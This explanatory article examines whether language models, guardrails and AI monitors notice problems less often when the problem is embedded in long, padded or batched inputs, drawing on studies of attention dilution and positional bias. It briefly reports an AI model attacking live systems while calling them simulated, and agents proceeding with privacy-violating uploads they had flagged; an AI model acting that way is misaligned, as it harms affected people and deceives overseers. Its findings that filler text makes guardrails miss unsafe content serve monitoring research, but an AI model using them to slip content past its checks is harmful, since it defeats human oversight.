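# Do AI models notice problems less when the problem sits inside a long or batched input?

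## What it means for a model to notice a problem, and how that is measured

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are now widely used to review code, screen documents for policy breaches, and read the logs of other AI systems for signs of misconduct. The material they need to check usually comes with other text around it, and a model that spots an error in a short excerpt may miss the same error in the full file. Knowing how often this happens, and what about the surrounding text causes it, matters most when no human also reads the file.

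Suppose a shop requires a manager's approval for any refund above $100, and nobody has approved a refund of $180. (The shop is made up, but Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing AI systems, contains a similar customer-service test with refunds capped at 100.) A model that is given only the policy and this refund, and asked whether anything is wrong, should have little trouble noticing the problem. The same refund, under the same policy, could also appear on page 40 of a quarterly report that the model has to summarise, as the seventeenth of 25 refunds that it must approve or reject in one reply, or, more realistically, two hundred steps into the record of an AI assistant that has been looking up orders and writing to customers. The refund is the item, meaning the piece of text, action or request that may contain a problem. It is standalone when the model sees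 it by itself, and embedded when it sits in the report, the batch or the record.

Models read text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word by OpenAI's estimate. The context is everything a model has been given when it answers, plus the part of the answer it has already written. Developer documentation such as Anthropic's *Context windows* describes falling accuracy and recall as a normal effect of a growing context, called "context rot". Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens to compute each new one. It gives each earlier token a weight and blends their information in proportion. The weights add up to one, so each token added to the context takes its share from a fixed total.

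An agent is a model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a database search or a payment system, reading the results and choosing the next step. Its transcript is the record of its messages, tool calls and tool results. A monitor is a model assigned to read another model's actions and flag problems, before or after the actions take effect.

### Three failures that look the same from outside

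Suppose the model pays the $180 refund without raising a flag. It may have failed to detect the breach, detected it without saying so, or mentioned it in its reasoning and paid anyway. Here, "detect" means only that something in the model's processing or output differs depending on whether the problem is present. It does not imply awareness.

Detection without a report is the hardest of these to establish, because the evidence has to come from inside the model. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, and check whether it can tell problem inputs from clean ones. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, used this method to find planted arithmetic errors that the models' stated confidence did not reveal. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it.

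Cases where a model states a problem and carries on anyway are easier to find, because the statement appears in its output. One computer-using agent in *Just Do It!?* (2025), running on GPT-4.1, reasoned correctly that uploading sensitive files to a public shared space would violate privacy, then began the upload. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three moves in a simple grid maze where the model correctly reported that its chosen direction was blocked but went that way regardless. These examples were selected as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) measures the mismatch by sorting each output by whether the agent's judgement was right and whether its action was right. On tasks that all required an external tool, a right judgement with a wrong action was more common than the reverse by about 43 percentage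 points for one large Qwen model. For the version of that model that reasons before answering, the difference on the same tasks was 2 points.

The break can also come after the model has done its part. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, with a second model judging its conversations. The judge wrote a note about a suspected bug on 125 of 220 conversations. None of the 125 registered as a failure at the release gate, because the gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few hard-coded checks, and never read the judge's output. Anyone who measured the gate alone would have called the judge blind. (Whether the notes were right is a separate matter. A judge that complains about 57% of conversations may be perceptive or merely fussy, and a count of complaints cannot settle which.)

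Self-monitoring is a model's checking of its own inputs, work and conduct. It happens in two different situations. In the first, the model is doing another task and has not been asked to look for problems. For example, a support agent might be processing a return when a tool result shows that the customer does not own the account. The model has to check for problems like this while it does the task. In the second, the work is finished, and the model is given the record and asked to review it. Checking is then the whole task, and the difficulty comes from the record's length and how much of it is unproblematic. A model could do well in one situation and badly in the other, so results from after-the-fact review don't necessarily apply to an agent in the middle of a task.

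### The same item, with and without its surroundings

Comparing how often monitors miss problems in long and short real transcripts does not isolate the effect of length. Long sessions tend to be long because the task was hard, and hard tasks may produce different errors, at later points, than easy ones. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) make this objection to natural agent records in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, noting that length varies together with difficulty, error type and error position.

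Researchers use a paired design to isolate the effect of a longer input. They test the model on an item by itself, then on the same item inside a longer input, and hold everything else fixed. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) applies this design to question answering. It starts with a short problem and inserts distracting text between the evidence and the question until the input reaches the desired length, keeping the evidence in one unbroken block. Any change in the answer is then due to the inserted text.

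Measuring whether a model notices problems also requires a clean twin for each defective item, as close to it as possible, such as the same $180 refund with approval for the one without. Testing both versions standalone and embedded gives four tests per item. Each test runs in its own call so that the model never sees the twins side by side. Han and colleagues use a matched clean twin at every length they test.

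Comparing a standalone item with the same item inside a longer input is fair only if both versions include whatever the judgement depends on. Some items can only be judged in context. If the manager approved a refund in an email forty messages earlier, cutting the refund out of the transcript removes the evidence that it was fine. Surrounding text can therefore help models judge an item. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) compared models that judged the second exchange of a conversation alone with models that also saw the first exchange. A few scores improved with the added context, most notably for Qwen-3-32B, but most models got slightly worse.

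### Catch rate, false alarm rate and J

With twins in hand, two rates describe a model's behaviour:

catch rate = defective items flagged ÷ all defective items

false alarm rate = clean items flagged ÷ all clean items

Papers also call the catch rate recall or the hit rate, and the false alarm rate goes by false positive rate or false rejection. Subtracting one from the other gives a single measure of discrimination, which statisticians know as Youden's index or informedness:

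J = catch rate − false alarm rate

A model that flags everything catches every problem but has a J of 0, as does a model that flags nothing or flags at random. A model that flags every problem and nothing else has a J of 1. The following numbers are invented.

| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 80% | 10% | 0.70 |
| Embedded, case A | 50% | 5% | 0.45 |
| Embedded, case B | 95% | 90% | 0.05 |

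Case B has the highest catch rate in the table and the worst discrimination. Someone who recorded only catches would conclude that embedding had improved the monitor. Suppose 10 refunds in every 1,000 break the shop's policy. The standalone check finds 8 of them and wrongly stops 99 good refunds. In case A, the model finds 5 and wrongly stops about 50 good refunds. In case B, it finds 9 or 10 but wrongly stops 891 good refunds, so the shop would switch it off.

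Something similar happens with real data. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports how often a model caught missing steps in chains of reasoning under three differently worded prompts. The model caught 31% with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed the kinds of error, with false alarms on 20% of clean chains in both cases. With a prompt aimed at omissions, it caught 90% but raised false alarms on 50% of clean chains. The values of J are 0.11, 0.59 and 0.40, so the prompt with the highest catch rate ranks second. J treats a missed breach and a false alarm as equally bad, but a deployer who disagrees can multiply the false alarm rate by a weight before subtracting it from the catch rate.

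Paired items also allow a stricter measure, the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, applied it to pairs of medical notes that differ by a single sentence, one version with an error and one without. Thirteen of 15 models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, although several had respectable F1 scores (F1 is a common measure that combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct). A model that flags every note scores an F1 of two-thirds on a balanced set but gets no pairs right. In most of the pairs where a model flagged both notes, it had cited the erroneous sentence in the note with the error, which suggests that the models struggled more with judging the sentence than with finding it.

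A model can score below the 25% chance line on pairs, though, and still do better than chance on J. Over a set of pairs, J equals the share with both twins right minus the share with both wrong. Coin-flipping gets 25% of each, so its J is 0. A model with 20% both right and 5% both wrong is below the 25% line, but its J is 0.15. Models tend to give near-identical notes the same verdict, which makes one twin right and the other wrong and so lowers both shares. All of these notes were standalone, so a model with a low J on a long input may also have a low J without the added length.

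A catch rate is hard to interpret without a clean control. Anthropic's 2026 assessment of cybersecurity tests that went wrong examined a run in which its model Claude Mythos 5 attacked systems on the live internet while describing them as a simulation. Investigators showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the run by itself and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies labelled 79% of the outputs as real. In its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly done so three times, about 1% of its actions. The direct question inflates this gap, because nobody had asked it during the run. The gap might also be inflated because the investigators had no matched outputs from an actual simulation to measure false alarms. Copies inclined to label everything real could have produced the same 79%. The comparison is fairer for a second model, an internal research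 system, because it covers a stretch in which that model was itself reasoning about whether the internet it could reach was real. The figures there were 66% in isolation and 31% in context.

### When only the threshold has moved

J has a weakness too, because a drop in it can have two different causes. Suppose a model gives every refund a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and flags those above some threshold. Embedding could lower all the scores by 20 points. The model would then catch fewer bad refunds and raise fewer false alarms, but the bad refunds would still rank above the good ones, so lowering the threshold by 20 would restore the original performance exactly. Embedding could instead scramble the scores, so that bad refunds look much like good ones. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because the bad refunds would no longer reliably rank above the good ones.

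A measure called AUC (area under the curve) distinguishes these. It is the probability that a randomly chosen defective item has a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. AUC does not depend on the threshold, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that it requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed. It does require graded scores, not just yes-or-no answers.

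If the scores of clean and defective items in the invented cases form two bell curves of equal width, a textbook assumption, then the standalone rates imply an AUC of 0.93. Case A implies an AUC of 0.88, and the best J any threshold could reach there is 0.59, compared with the 0.45 observed. So a little over half of the drop from 0.70 was a threshold shift, which recalibration would repair, and the rest was a real loss of ability to tell defective items from clean ones. Case B implies an AUC of 0.60 and a best J of 0.14, so recalibration would be of little use. A threshold shift alone can also lower J substantially. For example, raising the standalone threshold until the catch rate is 50% lowers J to 0.48 without changing the ranking.

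Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, has a pair of formulas for the same split. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, write them as

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. The distance d′ measures how far apart defective and clean items look to the model. The threshold c is positive for a model reluctant to flag and negative for one quick to flag. Plain accuracy blurs the two. On a test of when to call a tool, Dong and colleagues found two small models with almost identical balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, of which one hardly ever called the tool and the other called it most of the time.

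*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured a shift in models' threshold for reporting a problem. Five models audited restaurant recommendations against a set of customer reviews. Each recommendation was either sound or broke one stated requirement. The researchers varied how detailed an account of the assistant's checking came with the recommendation, and whether each review was labelled with the restaurant it described. Without the labels, going from no account to a detailed one left the catch rate at 99–100% but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%, so J fell from about 0.60 to 0.40. However, d′ did not fall (it went from 2.42 to 2.66), while c went from −0.94 to −1.59. The models flagged problems more readily, with no sign that they had become worse at telling sound recommendations from flawed ones. Catch rates that close to 100% make d′ hard to estimate precisely, so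 the figures support little more than the claim that it did not fall. Length alone probably did not cause the shift, since the longest account did no more harm than the detailed one. Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to the claims of verification, and found it mainly in three of the five models. Labelling the reviews made false alarms rarer, but in those three models they still rose as the account grew more detailed.

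A model's response threshold (c) shifts easily. In *Represented but misread* (2026), manipulations meant to bias a model's answers reliably shifted c in all 14 comparisons where it had room to move, but shifted discrimination (d′) in only 3. Embedding an item in a longer input changes most of the prompt, so we should expect the threshold to shift somewhat whether or not discrimination changes. Asking a model to be more vigilant can also shift the threshold. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) told a model to check whether questions rested on false premises, and the model then disputed 57% of the questions whose premises were sound.

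When a model's threshold shifts, *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) recommends asking the model for a graded verdict and applying the cut-off oneself, which works even for a commercial model whose internals are closed. The cut-off has to be set on labelled examples of the same length and kind as the real inputs, since one tuned on standalone refunds will be wrong for transcripts. The grades also have to distinguish correct verdicts from mistaken ones, and a model's stated confidence may not. In Chen and colleagues' study, the most suspicious auditor's confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a good recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

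## How surrounding text dilutes the evidence of a problem

Harmless text around an item can be enough to make a model miss the problem in it. The simplest explanation is arithmetic. Each layer of a model contains many attention heads, units that each compute their own set of attention weights. To get a token's weight, a head gives the token a score, raises e to the power of that score, and divides by the total over all the tokens. Suppose the "180" in the $180 refund scores 5 higher than each of n other tokens. Its weight is then

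e^5 / (e^5 + n)

The weight is about 0.60 with 100 other tokens, 0.13 with 1,000, and 0.015 with 10,000. The refund and its lead over every other token are the same in all three cases.

To keep half of the attention, the relevant token must outscore n other tokens by ln(n), a rule also given in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). That lead is about 4.6 for 100 other tokens and 9.2 for 10,000, so each tenfold increase in length raises it by 2.3. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version, called score dilution. If at least m other tokens score within Δ of the relevant one, its weight is at most 1/(1 + m·e^−Δ). The number of tokens with close scores therefore matters more than length itself. With 10,000 other tokens, the relevant token's weight is about 0.015 if they all trail by 5 and 0.997 if they all trail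 by 15. By this logic, a log full of similar refunds should dilute the evidence more than the same amount of unrelated text.

The toy calculation overstates the dilution in real models, which have hundreds of heads and can learn large score gaps. Some also correct for length. YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, and the Qwen models multiply attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length. Since ln(10,000) is twice ln(100), such a correction would double the toy token's lead from 5 to 10 and raise its weight at 10,000 tokens from 0.015 to 0.69. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, showed in a simplified model that logarithmic growth is the right rate. If the factor grows more slowly, attention spreads almost evenly across tokens, and if it grows faster, tokens stop attending to one another.

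Bansal and colleagues tested whether small Qwen3 models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) could find a planted error in inputs of different lengths. The error was either a single-line bug in 5 to 10,000 lines from a real code repository or an anomaly, such as a wrong balance or a payment applied twice, in a log of 25 to 500 bank transactions. As the surrounding text grew, accuracy fell sharply, and so did the attention on the relevant tokens. Both stayed higher when the researchers briefly retrained the model on the input being tested, changing only its query weights, which help determine which tokens it attends to. Letting the models reason before answering helped with short inputs, but the benefit nearly vanished with long ones. The researchers argue that the model computes its reasoning with the same diluted attention, so the reasoning can't recover evidence that the model never attends to.

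Each line added to the transaction logs is another sum to check, so the logs do not isolate the effect of dilution. Also, every input contained an error, so the results include no false alarm rate.

### Unsafe text inside Wikipedia articles

The most thorough measurements concern guardrails, models that screen prompts and replies for harmful content. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, took safe and unsafe samples from 17 public benchmarks and surrounded each with Wikipedia text, making inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. They first discarded any Wikipedia passage that any guardrail in a panel had flagged. They then ran 15 configurations (13 models, two of them in both strict and loose settings) on 30,400 inputs.

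The mean catch rate fell from 73% at the shortest length to 23% at the longest, while the share of safe inputs that the guardrails passed changed by only 1.3 points. Mean J fell from about 0.60 to 0.11. Results varied widely between guardrails, as these five show.

| Guardrail | Catch rate, 256 → 32,768 words | False alarm rate, 256 → 32,768 words | J, 256 → 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% → 69% | 19% → 20% | 0.65 → 0.49 |
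| PolyGuard-7B | 92% → 50% | 33% → 22% | 0.59 → 0.28 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 88% → 33% | 15% → 5% | 0.73 → 0.29 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66% → 15% | 8% → 2% | 0.58 → 0.13 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% → 0% | 16% → 43% | 0.70 → −0.43 |

WildGuard's negative J is partly an artefact. At the longest length, about 40% of its outputs could not be read as verdicts, and the researchers counted each of those as wrong. Those inputs, at roughly 44,000 tokens, also exceed the 32,000-token window of the Mistral model WildGuard is built on. But WildGuard was already catching only 14% at about 4,000 words, well inside that window.

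Average recall on safe text stayed nearly constant because decreases in some configurations offset increases in others. Four configurations passed fewer safe inputs because they produced many unreadable outputs. In the other eleven, the share of safe inputs passed was 3 to 17 points higher at the longest length than at the shortest. Those eleven both caught fewer problems and raised fewer false alarms, as would be expected if their threshold for flagging a problem had risen.

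The bell-curve assumption from the previous section allows a rough estimate of how much of the loss comes from a badly placed threshold. At the longest length, the best threshold would give LlamaGuard3 a J of about 0.40, compared with the 0.13 observed. Qwen3Guard would reach 0.47 instead of 0.29, and PolyGuard 0.30 instead of 0.28. Recalibration could then recover about 60% of LlamaGuard3's loss, 40% of Qwen3Guard's and very little of PolyGuard's. The rest of the loss is a decline in the models' ability to tell harmful content from safe content.

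The result doesn't depend on using Wikipedia as filler. When Chen, Wu and Hu tested six of the guardrails with real chat conversations, source code or Chinese text instead, catch rates fell by 41, 35 and 33 points respectively. Filler on the same topic as the unsafe sample did slightly less harm than random filler, by 2 to 4 points. Under the simplest dilution explanation, it should have done more harm, because similar text would compete hardest for attention. The researchers suggest that related text keeps the guardrail sensitive to risk.

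The comparison across lengths is less controlled than the paired design described earlier. The sample counts suggest that each sample appears at only one length, so the study compares large groups of similar samples rather than the same sample at different lengths. Even the shortest inputs contain some filler. Neither limitation could plausibly produce a 50-point drop, but small differences between lengths are less reliable.

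### From attention to score to verdict

The researchers measured attention inside six guardrails at the last token of the input, from which the model computes its verdict. They added up the attention from this token to the unsafe text and averaged it over all heads and layers. Between the shortest and longest inputs, this attention fell by a factor of 3 to 5, while the unsafe text's share of the words fell by a factor of about 128. The attention therefore fell much less than it would have if it were spread evenly over the input. A small set of heads accounts for much of the attention on the unsafe text, with the top 5% contributing between 28% and 52% of it in each guardrail.

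A guardrail model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and its verdict depends on the margin between the logits for "unsafe" and "safe". On unsafe samples, this margin shrank in all six guardrails as the filler grew. In several of them it fell below zero for many samples, which turned a correct "unsafe" into "safe". Across the 48 combinations of guardrail and length, attention, margin and catch rate rose and fell together even after the researchers controlled for length. The correlations were 0.65 between attention and margin and 0.83 between margin and catch rate. Only six models produced these 48 observations, so they are not independent, and the paper does not call the relationship causal.

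Experiments that hide part of the input give stronger evidence. On inputs of roughly 8,000 to 32,000 words, Chen, Wu and Hu hid everything except the unsafe text and the fixed wording of the prompt, and the catch rate rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead hid the unsafe text and left an equally long piece of random filler visible, the rate fell to 24.0%. Shortening the input therefore helps only if the unsafe text remains.

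The guardrail's flags on 24% of inputs with no unsafe text in view are false alarms, and some of its flags in the other two conditions presumably have the same cause. Subtracting 24 points from each of those catch rates leaves about 24% for the full input and 46% for the unsafe text alone. After this adjustment, the relative gain from removing the filler is larger than it is in the raw catch rates.

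A second intervention left the input unchanged and multiplied the attention from the final token to the unsafe text, in the selected heads only. Multiplying it by 2, 4 and 8 raised the catch rate by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads didn't help. So attention from the final token affects the verdict, but an eightfold increase recovers much less than hiding the filler does. Much of the loss probably happens earlier, as the model builds its representation of the text, or in heads outside the selected set.

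### Is it dilution or length?

Adding filler makes the input longer and makes the unsafe text a smaller part of it, and either change could lower the catch rate. As a control, *LongGuard* fills the whole input with copies of the unsafe sample, so the length grows but the unsafe share stays at 100%. The mean catch rate fell from 85% to 68% with copies and from 76% to 25% with neutral filler. (For the two models with two settings, these averages include only the strict setting.) *LongGuard* concludes that dilution is the main cause of the drop and that length accounts for a smaller part.

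The control is probably too easy, because a 100-word request appears more than 300 times in an input of 32,768 words, and a model needs to read only one copy properly to flag it. Some copies always sit at the very start and end, where models tend to find things most easily. A message that repeats the same request hundreds of times is also strange, and guardrails might flag it for that reason. The researchers repeated only unsafe samples, so nobody knows how often the guardrails would have flagged a harmless message repeated in the same way. The 18-point fall is therefore a poor estimate of how length affects detection of a single copy. It could easily be too low, but it could also be too high, because the six guardrails with measured internals showed no systematic fall in margin with repeated text. This suggests that much of the drop came from the other models, perhaps through unreadable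 outputs.

*LongGuard*'s conclusion seems to conflict with *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, in which Du, Tian and colleagues tried to remove dilution altogether. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to recite 1,000 multiple-choice problems contained in 30,000-token inputs, and it reproduced 970 word for word, as many as from short inputs. When they asked it to answer the problems instead, its accuracy was 24% lower than with short inputs, even though it could find the evidence.

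To make the filler less distracting, they then replaced the essays with blank space, which reduced the harm but didn't remove it. Next they masked the filler, so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy was still 21 points lower on the multiple-choice problems and 20 points lower on school mathematics. It fell 50 points on the simple task of adding three numbers from a list of 50. The corresponding losses for a small Mistral model were 12, 15 and 34 points. Dilution in the sense of the toy calculation can't explain these losses, because the models couldn't attend to the filler.

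However, the masked text still puts the evidence 30,000 positions away from the question. Du and colleagues also tested placing the evidence right next to the question, with blank space in front of both, and accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. But this blank space was not masked, so it could draw attention, and no single test removed both the competition for attention and the distance. Llama and Mistral encode the distance between tokens rather than each token's absolute position, so masked text in front of the evidence should change their computation very little. The effect that the paper attributes to length alone may therefore come from distance, plus any attention the padding still attracts. The researchers link the drop to a positional bias that models acquire in training.

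On this reading, the two studies are compatible. *LongGuard*'s control fills the input with copies of the unsafe text, so one copy is always close to the verdict and the control can't show any harm from distance. Its masking test should reveal that harm, provided the visible text keeps its original position. In that test the guardrails caught 70%, compared with about 79% for the same six at 256 words. Distance may explain the gap of roughly 8 points, but so could a different mix of samples.

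The tasks also differ. A guardrail can often recognise a harmful request immediately, whereas a mathematics problem requires several steps that build on each other. Dilution probably matters most for problems that are obvious once the model attends to them, and distance probably matters most for problems that the model has to work out. An experiment could settle this by placing defective items and otherwise identical clean versions near the verdict or far from it, with the filler either visible or masked. Neither study did this, and Du and colleagues did not test error detection.

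Padding may do harm in a third way, by shortening the model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put passages of Shakespeare in front of olympiad mathematics problems. Qwen3.5-27B wrote 43% less reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. For gpt-oss-120b, the reasoning halved and accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%, while Gemini 3 Flash lost only 2.5 points. The Shakespeare did not confuse the models, which dismissed it in a phrase or ignored it. On easier problems, the reasoning that Qwen3-32B dropped was mostly checking. Its reasoning was 12% shorter up to the first candidate answer and 36% shorter after it.

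A follow-up experiment shows that the padding itself has this effect. Rodionov and colleagues deleted the last 64 tokens of nearly finished reasoning and had the model continue from that point with different amounts of padding in the prompt. The model stopped reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no padding, 26% with 128 tokens of padding and 46% with 16,000. Words that introduce second thoughts, such as "wait" and "but", became about half as common with the longest padding. The experiment covered only mathematics, but a monitor that double-checks less would have fewer chances to notice an error it had missed.

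### Do stronger and newer models have the same weakness?

The guardrails in *LongGuard* have between 4 and 20 billion parameters, and their developers trained and tested them almost entirely on short text. A leading general model is therefore unlikely to lose 50 points. Even in the 2025 tests by Du and colleagues, GPT-4o lost nothing on the addition task with 30,000 tokens of blank space, and at most 7 points on the other three tasks.

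Larger models are also affected. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on questions about past conversations, giving them either the full history of about 113,000 tokens or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model family did better on the short version, including models that reasoned before answering. The Claude models showed the largest gap, mostly because they declined to answer from the full history, wrongly reporting that the information was missing. This looks more like a higher threshold for answering than an inability to find the answer. Chroma does not explain the mechanism.

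*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports the most encouraging result for newer models. It padded visual reasoning puzzles with other, unsolved puzzles. When the input grew from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%, but neither drop was statistically significant over ten runs. Under the toy rule, an eightfold increase in length requires an extra lead of only about 2, so a modest loss is not surprising. The comparison begins at 99,000 tokens, with 400 puzzles already in the prompt, so it can't show whether the models had already lost accuracy at shorter lengths.

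In *CL-bench* (2026), by contrast, every model did worse as the context grew. The benchmark tests whether models can learn new material from their context, and longer contexts contain more to learn, so length and difficulty rise together, as they do in natural agent records. More reasoning helped most at the longer lengths, unlike in the small models that Bansal and colleagues tested. Neither benchmark measures whether a model notices an error that nobody has pointed out. Padding alone can cause only small losses in recent models, but it is unclear how far this extends to spotting problems.

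### Scientific papers and retrieved documents

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find errors in the text that normally surrounds them, rather than in artificial padding. Its benchmark, SPOT, contains 83 recent scientific papers with 91 errors that the original authors had acknowledged. The papers average about 12,900 tokens and 18 images. Models were given a whole paper and asked to list every error. OpenAI's o3 found 21% of the errors, and no other model found more than about 10%.

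The researchers repeated the test on 36 of the errors, giving the models only the page that contained the error. They left out errors that spanned several sections and mathematical errors, which often depend on definitions elsewhere in the paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro's catch rate rose by 13.5 points and o3's by 8.5. Llama-4-Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained about 2 points each, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained nothing. Each of the 36 errors accounts for almost 3 points, so only the two larger gains mean much. The other three models had also found almost nothing in the full papers. Removing the surrounding pages doesn't help a model that can't recognise the error even on a single page.

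The gains also partly reflect causes other than dilution. Giving the model the right page reveals where the error is, and a model that reports only its strongest suspicions has fewer competing suspicions on one page than on twenty. Precision (the share of reported errors that are real) also rose by up to 4.7 points, but this is hard to interpret because one page offers fewer opportunities for false alarms, and the experiment included no error-free pages on which to measure a false alarm rate. The result is still useful in practice, because a reviewer who splits a paper into pages gets the benefit whatever its cause. However, that reviewer also has to read the false alarms from all the error-free pages, which the experiment did not count.

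Retrieved documents are another common kind of surrounding text. Many AI systems look up documents relevant to a user's question and add them to the prompt, so a guardrail may see both together. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrails on 6,795 harmful queries, with and without five harmless Wikipedia passages retrieved for each query. Adding the passages flipped 10.9% of verdicts on average, with a range of 3% to 24% across guardrails, and 72% of the flips went from right to wrong. When the guardrails judged replies instead of queries, 8.4% of verdicts flipped.

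A single document caused most of the flips, and going up to ten added little for most guardrails. Pure dilution would have produced steadily more flips as documents were added, so this looks more like a response to the presence of other text than to its quantity. Two guardrails fit dilution better in one respect. Between one document and ten, the share of flips that went from right to wrong rose from 55% to 95% for Llama Guard 4 and from 50% to 75% for Llama Guard 3. The extra text seems to have pushed these two further towards "safe".

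The documents also made guardrails more likely to call harmless queries safe. About 14% of verdicts on these queries flipped, but two-thirds of the flips were corrections, mostly of false alarms. Because the shift toward "safe" occurred whether or not the query was safe, at least part of the effect is a change in the threshold for flagging a query. She and colleagues suggest that guardrails may associate encyclopaedic text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when a more complicated input makes the verdict uncertain. They did not obtain graded scores, which would show whether the guardrails also became worse at telling safe queries from unsafe ones.

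Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents helped only a little. It made flips somewhat rarer in three of the five guardrails that judged queries, but in four of the five, a larger share of the remaining flips changed a correct judgment to an incorrect one.

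## Where in the input the problem sits

Moving an item within an input can change whether a model uses it, even if the input's length and contents stay the same. For example, a model might notice an unapproved $180 refund more easily on the last page of a report than halfway through. The best-known evidence for this effect is about whether models use facts that a question asks for, rather than whether they notice problems.

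### The lost-in-the-middle curve

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models real Google search questions, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer. A search system had picked the others for their relevance to the question. The researchers changed the position of the passage with the answer but kept the set of passages the same. With 20 passages, accuracy was as follows:

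| Place of the answer | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy formed a U-shaped curve across answer positions. With no passages, it answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from memory, slightly more than when the answer was in the tenth passage. Claude-1.3's accuracy varied by only about 4 points across positions. These inputs averaged about 3,000 tokens, which is very short by current standards.

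Liu and colleagues also gave models up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and asked for the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, but a long-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 45.6% when the wanted pair was in the worst position. It scored 100% when the researchers stated the wanted identifier before the list as well as after it. Models process each token using only the tokens before it, so a request that comes after the list can't affect how the model processes the list. Stating the question twice made little difference with the Wikipedia passages.

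Both tasks are easier than noticing a defect that nobody has pointed out. The model can match words in a search question against the passages, and it can match an identifier exactly. An instruction to find anything wrong with a report gives it nothing to match. Liu and colleagues' curve is therefore a reason to suspect that models overlook defects in the middle of an input, but it doesn't show that they do.

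### Why the middle might be weak

The proposed explanations involve the way models pass information between tokens, the way they encode position, and the data they learn from.

Most language models use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose an input has three tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to. After one layer, the last position is an equal mix of all three tokens. In the next layer, it again averages all three positions, but the first token now makes up all of the first position, half of the second and a third of the last, so its share rises to 61%.

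Real models also have residual connections, which add each layer's result to a token's existing contents instead of replacing them. If half of every token's contents carry over at each layer, the last token's share recovers and the middle token's share is the smallest.

| Share of the final result | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
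| Two layers with residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that if a model has no residual connections and its weights stay within bounds, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, even when attention is uneven. This would explain an advantage for the start of the input but not for the end. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) added residual connections and derived the exact U-shaped curve for evenly spread attention. Qwen2 and GPT-2 networks showed the same U-shape before any training, and a trained Qwen2 model kept roughly that shape.

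However, the derived curve does not fully explain Liu and colleagues' results. Its rise at the end is a spike on the last token, which in their prompts belongs to the cue for the answer, not the last passage. Something else has to spread the advantage back over the preceding text. Position encoding could do this, because the common methods tend to lower attention between distant tokens. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) combined all three mechanisms to predict how much each position influences the output in 30 model-dataset pairs. The average discrepancy from the measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a theory without residual connections.

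The architectural account of influence is therefore well supported. But influence on the output is not the same as accuracy, as Chowdhury also points out. Liu and colleagues' results show that architecture can't fully explain how accuracy varies with position. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 favoured only the end of the input, while the larger Llama-2 models, which also use causal masks and residual connections, showed a U-shaped accuracy curve. The accuracy of Flan-UL2, which reads its input without a causal mask, varied by only 1.9 points on inputs no longer than those in its training, but followed a U-shaped curve on longer ones.

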